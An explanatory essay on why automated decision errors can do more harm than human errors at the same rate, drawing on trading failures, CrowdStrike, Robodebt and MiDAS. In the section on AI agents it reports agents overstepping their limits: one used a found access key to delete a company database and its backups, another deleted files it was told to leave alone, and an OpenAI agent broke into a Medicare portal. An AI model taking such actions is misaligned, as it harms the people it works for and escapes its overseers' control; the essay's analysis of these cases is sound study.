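# Why machine errors scale differently from human errors

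## The argument that machine errors scale differently

Computer systems now make many decisions that people used to make unaided, in fields such as medical diagnosis, lending and hiring. They are commonly compared with people by error rate, the share of decisions that are wrong over a stated set of cases. Proponents of the argument that machine errors scale differently say that a machine can do much more harm than a person with the same error rate, because it acts faster, one fault recurs in every copy of it, and systems that learn from data cope worse than people do when their surroundings change. They are objecting to the defence that people make mistakes too, which can be offered for any system whose error rate is no higher than a person's.

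### The reply that people make mistakes too

The reply comes in milder and stronger versions. In *Stop Judging AI Using Standards You Don't Apply to Humans*, Miessler compares poor AI output to telephone customer service, amateur fiction and daytime talk shows, much of which is also poor. In *AI Makes Mistakes. So Does Everyone. Here's What Matters*, Honovich likens AI output to a first draft, which has dozens of problems whoever wrote it and improves with repeated revision. This is a fair point about drafts, and the scaling argument hardly applies to them, since a person reads a draft before it has any effect.

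Thurrott's *From the Editor's Desk* attributes most technological disasters to human error, including the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty security software update crashed Windows computers around the world. Human error may well have caused the failure, but that doesn't explain how far it spread. Someone made the mistake once, and the update then reproduced it on each computer it crashed.

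The same error rate can cause different amounts of harm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a hundred pharmacies each fill 100 prescriptions a day, with pharmacists doing the checking, and that one prescription in a thousand goes out with the wrong dose. That makes about ten wrong doses a day, in different shops and with different drugs, and 3,650 in a year. Suppose instead that one program does the checking in all hundred pharmacies and makes no mistakes for 364 days. On the last day of the year, a large supplier changes how its labels give the strength of a tablet, the program keeps reading them the old way, and 3,650 people go home with the wrong dose. Both error rates are 0.1 per cent over the year, but the program's errors do more harm because a health service that can routinely treat ten such patients a day cannot treat 3,650 in one evening.

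The example works only because harm here grows faster than the number of errors. If each mistake did the same harm regardless of what else went wrong that day, as with a misspelt name on a letter, the pharmacists and the program would do equal harm. The program may even be better, because one repair removes its whole year's errors, while the pharmacists will make another ten tomorrow. The program's measured error rate would also have been zero throughout the first 364 days.

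### Terms

A learned system, such as a language model, is a program whose behaviour its builders fitted to data instead of writing it out rule by rule, as they would for an ordinary payroll program. A copy is one running instance of a program or model that runs in many places. A distribution is the mix of cases a system handles, including how often each kind occurs and what the right answer is. Researchers use the term distribution shift when the distribution in use differs from the one in the training data, which can happen in several ways.

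Robustness is how well performance holds up under such a shift, and fragility is the lack of it. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) uses the word a little more widely, for sustained performance when either the environment or the task changes, and treats it as a matter of degree. Even the best possible driver, human or machine, does worse in snow, so the more robust of two drivers is the one whose performance drops less. Showing that a machine got worse when conditions changed is therefore not enough to show that it is less robust than people, because people might have got just as much worse.

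### The premises and the conclusion

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. A machine makes decisions faster than people can review them, so a failing machine does more before someone stops it.
2. Every copy of a system runs the same program or model, so a fault in one copy is present in all of them, and the same circumstances bring it out in all of them.
3. When the distribution shifts, a learned system's error rate rises further than a person's would, often with no outward sign.

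A learned system that matches people's error rate in testing may still do more harm in use than people would, so a good error rate is not enough reason to deploy it where conditions change and wrong decisions have serious consequences.

The premises about speed and repetition apply to computers generally. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) recounts how eight F-22 fighter jets, on their first deployment to the Pacific, lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line. The aircraft shared a flaw and met the condition that exposed it at the same time, none of which depends on machine learning.

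The story also shows that ordinary software can be fragile, so the third premise does not cleanly separate it from learned systems. Jensen and colleagues write that brittleness can afflict nearly any computational system but is most worrying in learned ones, where performance can drop steeply after a seemingly incidental change and the system can be "confidently wrong" when it does. Learned systems are also harder to check beforehand. An engineer who thought to ask about the date line could in principle have looked up how the program handled it, but a learned system has no such line of code to look up because nobody wrote the corresponding rule.

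Speed and repetition don't change the error rate, but they do change how much harm results from it. Fragility makes the measured rate less reliable, because a rate measured on one data distribution may not hold on another. A critic can therefore accept part of the argument and reject the rest. Even if learned systems turned out to be as robust as people, a fault present from the start would still recur in every copy.

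How much speed matters depends on the correction time, which runs from the first wrong decision of a failure until someone stops it. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm that a failing system can do before a person can correct it. Correction usually has to wait until somebody notices the failure, and an error rate does not measure how long that takes. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 exchanges between people and chatbots and found that in 79 per cent of the failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. When they replaced the original 2024 answers with answers from three current models, failures became much rarer, but the great majority of those that remained were still invisible in this sense. Some users who gave no sign may have noticed the failure and gone elsewhere, so 79 per cent is an upper limit on the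 share of failures that users missed. An operator who relies on complaints to find faults would miss the failure in either case.

The argument that machines repeat errors more than people do depends on people varying more. *The Human-or-Machine Matter* (2023) lists two relevant differences: people make more mistakes than machines, and different people doing the same task vary more than different machines of the same model. Both claims can be true, but the scaling argument needs only the second. Speed and scale are also much of the reason for using these systems. *Where AI Provides Value*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, lists them first among AI's advantages. An operator who slowed a system to human pace would limit its errors but lose much of its usefulness.

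### Where the argument comes from

The argument has no recognised founding text, and its parts appeared in different places. An early statement of fragility came from machine learning research. In June 2015 Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* that learned models tend to be opaque, monolithic, fragile and poorly understood. By "fragile" he meant that a model can perform arbitrarily badly when the data is distributed differently from its training data. He cited a result by Hal Daumé and Daniel Marcu, in which a program that picked out names in text was right 92 per cent of the time on one dataset and 58 per cent of the time on another that looked much like it. Steinhardt also expected advanced AI to learn so fast that its abilities might change too quickly for trial and error, which is a different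 worry from the harm a fixed system does before someone stops it.

A few months later, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, treated the same weakness as a problem of software quality. They asked that automated vehicles and home robots behave well in unforeseen situations and with surprising inputs. They suggested a second process that would watch the system, check its behaviour against the designers' intentions, and intervene or raise an alarm. They also argued that a system could pose risks without being especially intelligent if it controlled, say, a large part of the financial markets without careful oversight.

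Scharre, at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, came closest to making the whole argument. He wrote about autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets on their own. A weapon that failed might keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. A software flaw in one weapon would probably be present in every identical one, so he told militaries to consider how much damage the whole fleet could do. He also wrote that automated systems fail badly outside the bounds of their programming. He never joined these points in a single statement, and he compared weapons that wait for a person's approval with weapons that do not, which is narrower than comparing machines with people. The
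 systems he described as brittle mostly follow written rules, and he treated neural networks as a harder case.

He grants that people err in war and that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. But he argues that people are "idiosyncratic", and that thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. This seems to me the right contrast, though it is too strong as a general rule.

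People who share training or a prejudice can make the same errors. For example, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cites studies in which judges tended towards racial bias when setting bail.

That remark comes from an article on robustness that CSET published during the COVID-19 pandemic, which brought the point about fragility into policy discussions. According to the article, learned systems handle change badly and are even worse at detecting it. In its assessment, most trouble will come where opponents have a reason to deceive the system and where a relationship that everyone took for granted suddenly stops holding. Web search and translation are less of a concern, because fresh data keep arriving and no single decision carries high stakes. The risk also depends on how long a failure can safely last. A poacher who slips past a detection system may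 still get caught later, whereas even a brief failure in a military system can be catastrophic.

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, observed that powerful technology magnifies both design errors and human failures, just as an angry man can do more harm with a machine gun than with his fists. On this view, Thurrott can be right that the error is human even though the machine accounts for its size. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, listed robustness as one of four problems for the field to research.

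*Humans are very reliable agents*, a blog post by alyssavance (2022), argued that test scores describe average performance, while driving or surgery requires the worst cases to go well too. The US has about one road death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, that is one fatal decision in ten billion, compared with roughly one error in a thousand for the best models on an easy test of reading handwritten digits. Readers noted in the comments that the driving figure counts only fatal decisions, while the digit figure counts every error. One added that drivers can correct most bad decisions with their next one. Others said that people have spent generations arranging jobs, roads and institutions so that human mistakes seldom end in disaster.

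### A rival account: strange errors

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that language models don't follow the familiar pattern of human error. Human errors come at the edges of a person's knowledge, cluster, and increase with fatigue, and the person who makes them will often admit to not knowing. Safeguards against human error work because of this pattern. Casinos rotate their dealers because tired people make mistakes, and hospital staff write on a limb before surgery so that the surgeon operates on the correct one. By contrast, a model may be as likely to be wrong about whether cabbages eat goats as about a calculus problem, and it is equally confident either way. Schneier and Sanders think this weirdness, rather than the frequency or severity of the mistakes, sets AI mistakes apart.

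A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee had already described "striking divergences" between computer and human errors, such as the errors that a pair of glasses can cause in face recognition systems (openparliament.ca, 2022). Schneier and Sanders qualify their claim by noting that models give different answers to slightly different wordings, but so do people in opinion polls, and that some of the tricks that get models to break their rules resemble those that work on people. Their essay relies on examples and on the models of early 2025.

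How closely machine errors resemble human ones is measurable. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), a study of image recognition under distortion, uses a statistic called error consistency. It starts from the share of images on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, *o*, and the share one would expect by chance from their accuracies, *e*. Error consistency is then

κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

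If both are right 90 per cent of the time, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they err on exactly the same images, *o* and κ are both 1. With the same error rates but independent errors, *o* is 0.82 and κ is zero.

Schneier and Sanders's account implies a low κ between models and people. The scaling argument requires a high κ between copies of a model, and it would hold even if models erred exactly as people do. Using separate products may not avoid the problem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would produce.

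The accounts conflict over where errors occur. Schneier and Sanders see them as scattered across topics, whereas the fragility premise implies that they cluster in cases that differ from the training data. In other respects the accounts support each other, since confident, unfamiliar mistakes probably take longer to notice and therefore to correct.

They also lead to different remedies. Schneier and Sanders suggest training models to make more human-like mistakes, which existing safeguards would catch. That could shorten a failure, but every copy of the model would still share the mistake. They also suggest asking a model the same question several times in different words and combining the answers. This should help with random errors, but much less with a fault that produces the same wrong answer every time.

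## Harm done before anyone can stop it

The argument's first premise is that a failing machine does more than a failing person before someone stops it. For this argument, a system's speed is the number of decisions it makes within the correction time, not the number it makes per second. A chess program that examines millions of positions a second can do no harm if its owner reviews each move before playing it, while a program that approves one loan a minute will approve more than half a million if it runs unwatched for a year.

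### Damage potential and human control

Scharre divides the risk of using a system into the probability that it fails and the consequences if it does. Damage potential is part of the consequences and depends mainly on two things. The first is the inherent hazard, which is how much harm the system can do in its operating environment if it performs its task wrongly. A faulty self-driving car can kill someone, whereas a faulty toaster burns the bread, and the car is less hazardous on a closed track than in a crowded street. The second is the time between failure and corrective action, and how fast the system acts during that time. For weapons, he also counts the ammunition on board and the weapon's range, since both limit what it can destroy before it stops.

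How quickly an error is corrected depends largely on the type of human control. A semi-autonomous system performs a task and then waits for a person to approve the next step. A supervised system continues unless the person watching it steps in. A fully autonomous system runs without anyone able to observe it and intervene in time, as a thermostat does when nobody is home.

Speed alone can make a supervised system fully autonomous in practice, because the person watching needs time to notice a problem and decide what to do. Scharre's example is a self-driving car with a steering wheel for emergencies. The wheel adds real safety in a slow car with an attentive driver, but at highway speed in dense traffic it gives "merely the illusion of control". He also concedes that even when a system waits for people's approval, they may learn of a failure only after it has happened. They can still stop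 the system from repeating the mistake many times.

### The arithmetic

The harm from one failure is roughly

harm = decisions per hour × error rate × harm per error × correction time.

The error rate here is the rate during the failure, which may be far above the system's usual rate. Suppose a clerk and a program both decide benefit claims, and both start getting 2 per cent of them wrong when a rule changes. Each wrong decision costs a claimant $50, and a supervisor discovers the problem after 40 working hours.

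| | Clerk | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per hour | 10 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 2% |
| Harm per error | $50 | $50 |
| Correction time | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Harm | $400 | $400,000 |

To hold the program to the clerk's $400, the supervisor would have to stop it within 2.4 minutes.

The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the program also decides a thousand times as many claims. When the total number of decisions is fixed, speed alone adds no errors. Suppose the office has 100,000 claims to decide and nobody ever checks the decisions. The program would decide 2,000 claims wrongly within ten hours, and the clerk would decide the same number wrongly over about five years.

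Speed matters again once someone checks the work. If the supervisor looks at the clerk's work at the end of the first week, the clerk has made eight wrong decisions and the supervisor can prevent the other 1,992. The program finishes the whole pile before that check, so the supervisor can't prevent any of its wrong decisions. The number of decisions also seldom stays fixed. When a decision costs almost nothing, organisations make many more, including some that they would never have paid a person to make.

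The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which is wrong for the pharmacies in the earlier example and for markets, where each sale can lower the price of the next. It also leaves out repair, which can undo some kinds of harm but not others.

### Failures in financial markets

The best-documented cases come from trading, where regulators can reconstruct events almost to the second. The clearest is the failure at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, on 1 August 2012. The US stock market regulator, the SEC, describes it in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that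 had once turned that function on. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares without testing the function again. On 1 August the eighth server therefore kept buying and selling for customers whose orders it had already filled.

At Knight Capital, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 397 million shares within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, and *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reports that this pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy. The loss was about $10 million a minute, but only about $115 a trade. Staff placing orders by hand could also have made a $115 mistake, but they could not have repeated it 4 million times in 45 minutes.

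Knight had chances to stop the failure sooner. From 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, its computers sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that named the program and the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a very large holding build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The program was a supervised system in Scharre's sense, but its supervisors took 45 minutes to stop it.

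The SEC blamed Knight's management for these gaps and wrote that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the episode. This fits the reply that the real error is usually human. But the SEC also restated the premise about speed when it wrote that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

The program at the centre of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 did what its user had asked. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the commission that regulates US futures trading, reports that an investment firm used the program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion. The contracts, known as E-Minis, follow the S&P 500 share index. The program's fixed rule was to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's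 *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders and other buyers bought the contracts at first. Then trading volume rose, and the rule made the program sell faster just as buyers were becoming scarce.

Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the program sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out $1 trillion in market value. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Their price then steadied and began to recover, but by then individual shares were also running short of buyers. The program kept selling as the market rose, until 2:51.

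One program accounts for at most part of the trillion. Chilton found "no one culprit" and pointed out that bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day. The formula fits this case less well than it fits Knight's, because the harm came from how the sales affected one another and no single decision was plainly an error.

Three years later a false report had a similar effect. On 23 April 2013, Syrian hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced explosions at the White House. Shares lost $136 billion in value and recovered three minutes later, according to CSET. CSET partly blames analytics programs that rated the tweet as reliable, but says the full story is still unknown. The programs appear to have missed that no other reliable source was reporting an explosion. People also traded on the news, so machines did not make all the errors.

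The $1 trillion and $136 billion figures are poor measures of harm because both were falls in price that soon reversed. The people who sold near the bottom lost money, and whoever bought from them gained. Knight's $460 million loss was far smaller, but the firm never got the money back.

These cases support the premise about speed for computers in general but provide little evidence about learned systems. Knight's program and the E-Mini seller followed written rules, and CSET calls the programs that read the tweet a precursor to machine learning.

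### AI agents

Learned systems can now cause harm at the same speed. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands itself, for instance to edit files or change a database. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reported that a coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) identifies the company as PocketOS, a startup. According to Smith, the agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code, used it to reach the database, and deleted the backups as well.

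That September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in just over 100 seconds. The story rests on the developer's account, which *«Я щось зламав»* (InternetUA, 2026) gives in more detail. The developer had given the agent 11 repair jobs and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten went well, but in the eleventh, the test copy contained 614 folders that were really pointers to the original files. While cleaning up, the agent followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which it was meant to delete. It also destroyed the saved versions from which the developer could have restored the rest.

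A few bad decisions by each agent were enough, because an ordinary delete command then did the damage, as it would have if a person had typed it. In the formula, these accidents have few errors and a very large harm per error. The agents' speed mattered less than the absence of a person between the decision and the command. Someone who had to approve each command might have stopped both deletions, though many people would not have read the eleventh job closely after ten had succeeded.

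Once the deletion had started, nobody could realistically have understood it and stepped in within nine seconds, so only repair was possible. Commenters on Reddit criticized the developer for neglecting basic precautions. They had a point, since a backup that the agent could not reach would have kept the loss small, however fast the files disappeared.

In 2026, an OpenAI agent quickly broke into an Australian government website, but people took months to find out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance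 scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. It e-mailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency's staff first saw the e-mail almost 36 hours later and confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was unhappy with how long OpenAI had taken to report the breach.

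The harm was small despite the delay. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reported that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agent had seen aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data. A long delay increases the harm only if the system keeps doing harm, and there is no sign that this agent continued its access. But the delay left open a security flaw that someone else could have used.

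Part of the delay probably arose because agents are cheap to run, so there were too many runs for people to check directly. OpenAI found the breach in a review that covered billions of agent runs. At one minute per run, one person working full-time would need more than 8,000 years to check a single billion. The time it takes to correct an error therefore depends on how well automatic searches pick out the few runs that matter.

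### Whether machines also correct errors faster

A defender of automation can reply that machines also find and repair errors quickly, which would shorten the correction time and cancel out their speed. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash is good evidence for this. It came just as the E-Mini reached its lowest price of the day (IFM, 2011), and no committee could have met in time to order it. But *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) points out that battlefields have no such safeguards.

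Fast failures can also be easier to see. Knight's staff noticed the account growing as soon as the market opened, whereas a clerk who gets eight claims wrong in a week may go on doing so for years. But Knight's computers had detected the fault and sent e-mails about it before the market opened, which made no difference because the warnings depended on people reading them.

Software security provides a much larger test. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its AI models to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that models found under 20 per cent of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026. Fixing has not kept up. Poireault's Infosecurity Magazine article, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers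 Few Fixes* (2026), reports that the project had produced 37,966 findings by 2 November. Anthropic's public register listed 4,866 flaws that it had reported to the software's maintainers, and only 217 more that they had fixed. The security firm VulnCheck, whose analysis is the basis for the article, calculated in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that findings had grown by 11,813 since early September and fixes by 15.

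Human checking is a large part of the bottleneck. In October Anthropic had over 29,000 possible flaws to check and had reviewed about 6,000 of them by hand. The checking is necessary because many reports are wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer program cURL, received 45 reports from the project. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were confirmed but minor. Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, which gets the reports out faster but leaves the maintainers to do the checking.

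The figure of 217 is probably too low. VulnCheck itself counted 442 published flaws that it could trace to Anthropic, about twice as many as the register showed as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also notes that the register covers only open-source software, so it leaves out repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Even 442 fixes, though, would be less than a tenth of the flaws reported.

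The backlog is also only indirect evidence about correction time, because an unused flaw is not yet doing harm, and VulnCheck knew of attackers using only two of the 442. The backlog does show that faster detection shortens correction time only as far as people can keep up with the results. The trading pause avoided this problem because the exchange had decided beforehand what would trigger the pause and what would happen next.

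Automating repairs would shorten the queue, but a repair can also be wrong. While Knight's program was still trading, the firm's engineers tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where the new code worked. This switched on the old function on those servers, and they began sending unwanted orders too.

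## One fault repeated in every copy

After Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven working servers, all eight made the same mistake. High volume alone doesn't have this effect. A program that decides 10,000 cases a day will make more mistakes than a clerk who decides ten, but if the mistakes have unrelated causes, their number stays fairly steady from day to day. A shared fault tends to make many decisions wrong at once.

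### How correlation changes the total

Suppose a system makes *N* decisions, each with probability *p* of being wrong, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the errors in any two of them. At *ρ* = 0 the errors are independent. At *ρ* = 1 the decisions are either all right or all wrong. The number of errors then has

mean = *Np*

variance = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

Each decision contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, and each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of decisions adds *ρp*(1 − *p*). The mean does not contain *ρ* at all. For 10,000 decisions and an error probability of 1 per cent, the results are:

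| Correlation *ρ* | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 315 |
| 1 | 100 | 995 |

With independent errors, nearly every batch of 10,000 decisions contains between 70 and 130 errors. When errors are perfectly correlated (*ρ* = 1), 99 per cent of batches contain none and the rest contain 10,000 each. Even a correlation of 0.1 can produce batches with either about 1,100 errors or none, if each batch has a one-in-eleven chance of a fault that makes 11 per cent of its decisions wrong.

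Making more decisions does not average this variation away. Over a million independent decisions, the standard deviation is only about 1 per cent of the expected number of errors, but at *ρ* = 0.1 it is still more than three times the expected number.

A program that follows fixed rules either has a given fault or does not, so when *ρ* = 1, a *p* of 1 per cent is the estimated chance, before anyone finds out, that the fault exists, rather than the share of decisions that are wrong. Once one decision has turned out wrong, the probability that another is also wrong is *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*), which is still 1 per cent for independent errors but 10.9 per cent at *ρ* = 0.1 and 100 per cent at *ρ* = 1. The first complaint about an automated system therefore deserves more attention than the first complaint about a clerk.

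*Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building software around learned models, contrasts software with the steel axles of a train. Axles break largely independently of one another, so engineers can calculate how much safety a spare adds. Software fails on the inputs that trigger a bug, and a second copy fails on the same inputs. The chapter's example for learned systems is an obstacle detector that is right 99.99 per cent of the time on average but consistently misses people in wheelchairs.

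### Robodebt and MiDAS

Australia's government produced one of the best-documented cases with Robodebt, a scheme to find welfare recipients it had overpaid. By law, benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. But the scheme took the income employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, averaged it across the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the person didn't explain the difference, the system raised a debt.

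The rule works only for someone on a steady wage. A person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose the job and claim benefits in the second half. If the employer's record covers the whole year, averaging gives A$1,000 for each of 26 fortnights. The person truthfully declared no income while on benefits, but now appears to have concealed A$1,000 every fortnight.

The department had previously investigated about 20,000 of the roughly 300,000 discrepancies it found each year, according to the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). An officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, according to the royal commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).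 Only about 40 per cent of recipients had made contact in the department's 2015 trials, so it could expect averaging to decide most cases. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online system.

The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. At the old pace of 20,000 files a year, reaching 433,000 people would have taken more than 21 years.

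These figures cover debts without a legal basis, but some of the recipients had probably been overpaid and owed money. Glenn also found that averaging sometimes worked in a recipient's favour. The true error rate is therefore unknown.

Glenn also concluded in 2017 that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department when it made the decision. That finding concerned whether the program applied its rules correctly, which it did. But the rules used an average instead of the fortnightly earnings the law depends on, and checking the program against its specification could not have revealed that fault.

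Michigan's unemployment agency also automated fraud accusations. Its system, MiDAS, flagged a claim, sent the claimant a questionnaire, and reached a finding using logic trees, which are fixed sequences of yes-or-no tests. It then issued a notice and began collecting the money, including by taking tax refunds and part of people's wages, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. A summary of the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), an appeal ruling in the same case, explains that not returning the questionnaire led to a finding of fraud, as did choosing certain multiple-choice answers. Claimants could therefore be found to have committed fraud because they had moved and never received the questionnaire. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that a glitch in importing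 data also meant the system often accused people without having all the information it needed.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and a state review of some of them found that 93 per cent of those reviewed were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency later reviewed about 28,000 cases and announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reversed 47.5 per cent of those it had examined in 2017. Estimates of the number of people wrongly accused range from at least 20,000, in Government Technology's article, to about 40,000, in an explainer by the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

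The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, according to its statement *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The people it had accused waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

### The CrowdStrike update

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 repeated a fault within minutes, rather than over years as Robodebt and MiDAS did. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and receives frequent updates describing new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a version released that February, in which one part of the software expected 21 inputs but another supplied only 20.

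The mismatch did no harm for months because every test and earlier update accepted any value for the twenty-first input, so the program never read it. On 19 July, a new update required a specific value there. The program tried to read a twenty-first item that didn't exist, accessed memory it was not allowed to use, and crashed Windows. The company had not released the update in stages. A staged release might have exposed the problem on a small number of machines first.

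The faulty update was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to an earlier review by CrowdStrike. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate that it affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, or roughly 109,000 a minute. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices, but the update disrupted organisations including hospitals and airlines.

The case shows that a shared fault needs a shared trigger before it does damage. Every copy of the affected version had contained the mismatch since February, but five months of normal operation had not revealed it. The update then triggered the fault in millions of copies at almost the same time. Computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes had the same fault but were unaffected.

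None of these three failures came from a learned system. Robodebt and MiDAS applied rules that people had written, and CrowdStrike distinguishes the content that failed from the learned models in the same product. The three cases are evidence that one fault can repeat in every copy, but they are not evidence that learned systems are fragile.

### Language models and random error

Copies of a language model may not all give the same wrong answer to a question. Most learned models always give the same output for the same input, but a language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies given the same question calculate the same probabilities, yet one may answer wrongly and the other correctly.

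Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of the error in language models is systematic and how much is random. They put each question to the same model at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

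The researchers tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The share of error due to variance rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, which could explain this, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still much less consistent, though about equally accurate. In one family of models, larger versions were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy.

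On long and difficult tasks, copies of a language model probably repeat one another's mistakes less than copies of an ordinary program do. But the result concerns proportions, so a larger model can make fewer errors of both kinds while random errors become a bigger share of the total. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear right answers, and they expect bias to dominate where developers train a model towards the wrong goal. Robodebt had the equivalent problem in a written rule, which produced the same kind of error each time.

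The two kinds of error correspond to different values of *ρ*. In a hypothetical example, three models each get 10 per cent of answers wrong, and many copies of each model answer the same randomly chosen question.

| How the model errs | *ρ* between copies | Effect of taking the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong on one question in ten | 1 | None |
| Wrong 40% of the time on one question in four | 0.33 | Removes nearly all errors |
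| Wrong 10% of the time on every question | 0 | Removes nearly all errors |

All three would get the same score on an ordinary test that asks each question once. Only repeated questioning distinguishes them.

Hägele and colleagues tried a similar remedy on o4-mini. They collected 320 answers to each question in a science test and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change. The method suits questions better than actions, because an agent that has deleted a database cannot go back and average that attempt with others.

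Random errors can still have a shared cause. Suppose a change in the questions raises every copy's chance of a wrong answer from 1 per cent to 30 per cent. Then 10,000 answers will contain about 3,000 errors instead of 100, even if no two errors are alike. So the premise holds for language models in a weaker form, in which every copy has the same raised chance of error but only some copies err, at random.

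### Whether institutions repeat errors too

A critic can object that people also repeat one another's mistakes once an institution gives them the same rule or training, and Robodebt supports the objection. From July 2015, a year before the online system began, staff applied the same approach by hand. Glenn reports that they investigated 100,000 discrepancies, about five times as many as the department used to handle in a year. Without the online system, much of the increase must have come from relying on employers' annual figures without confirming them, or from extra staff.

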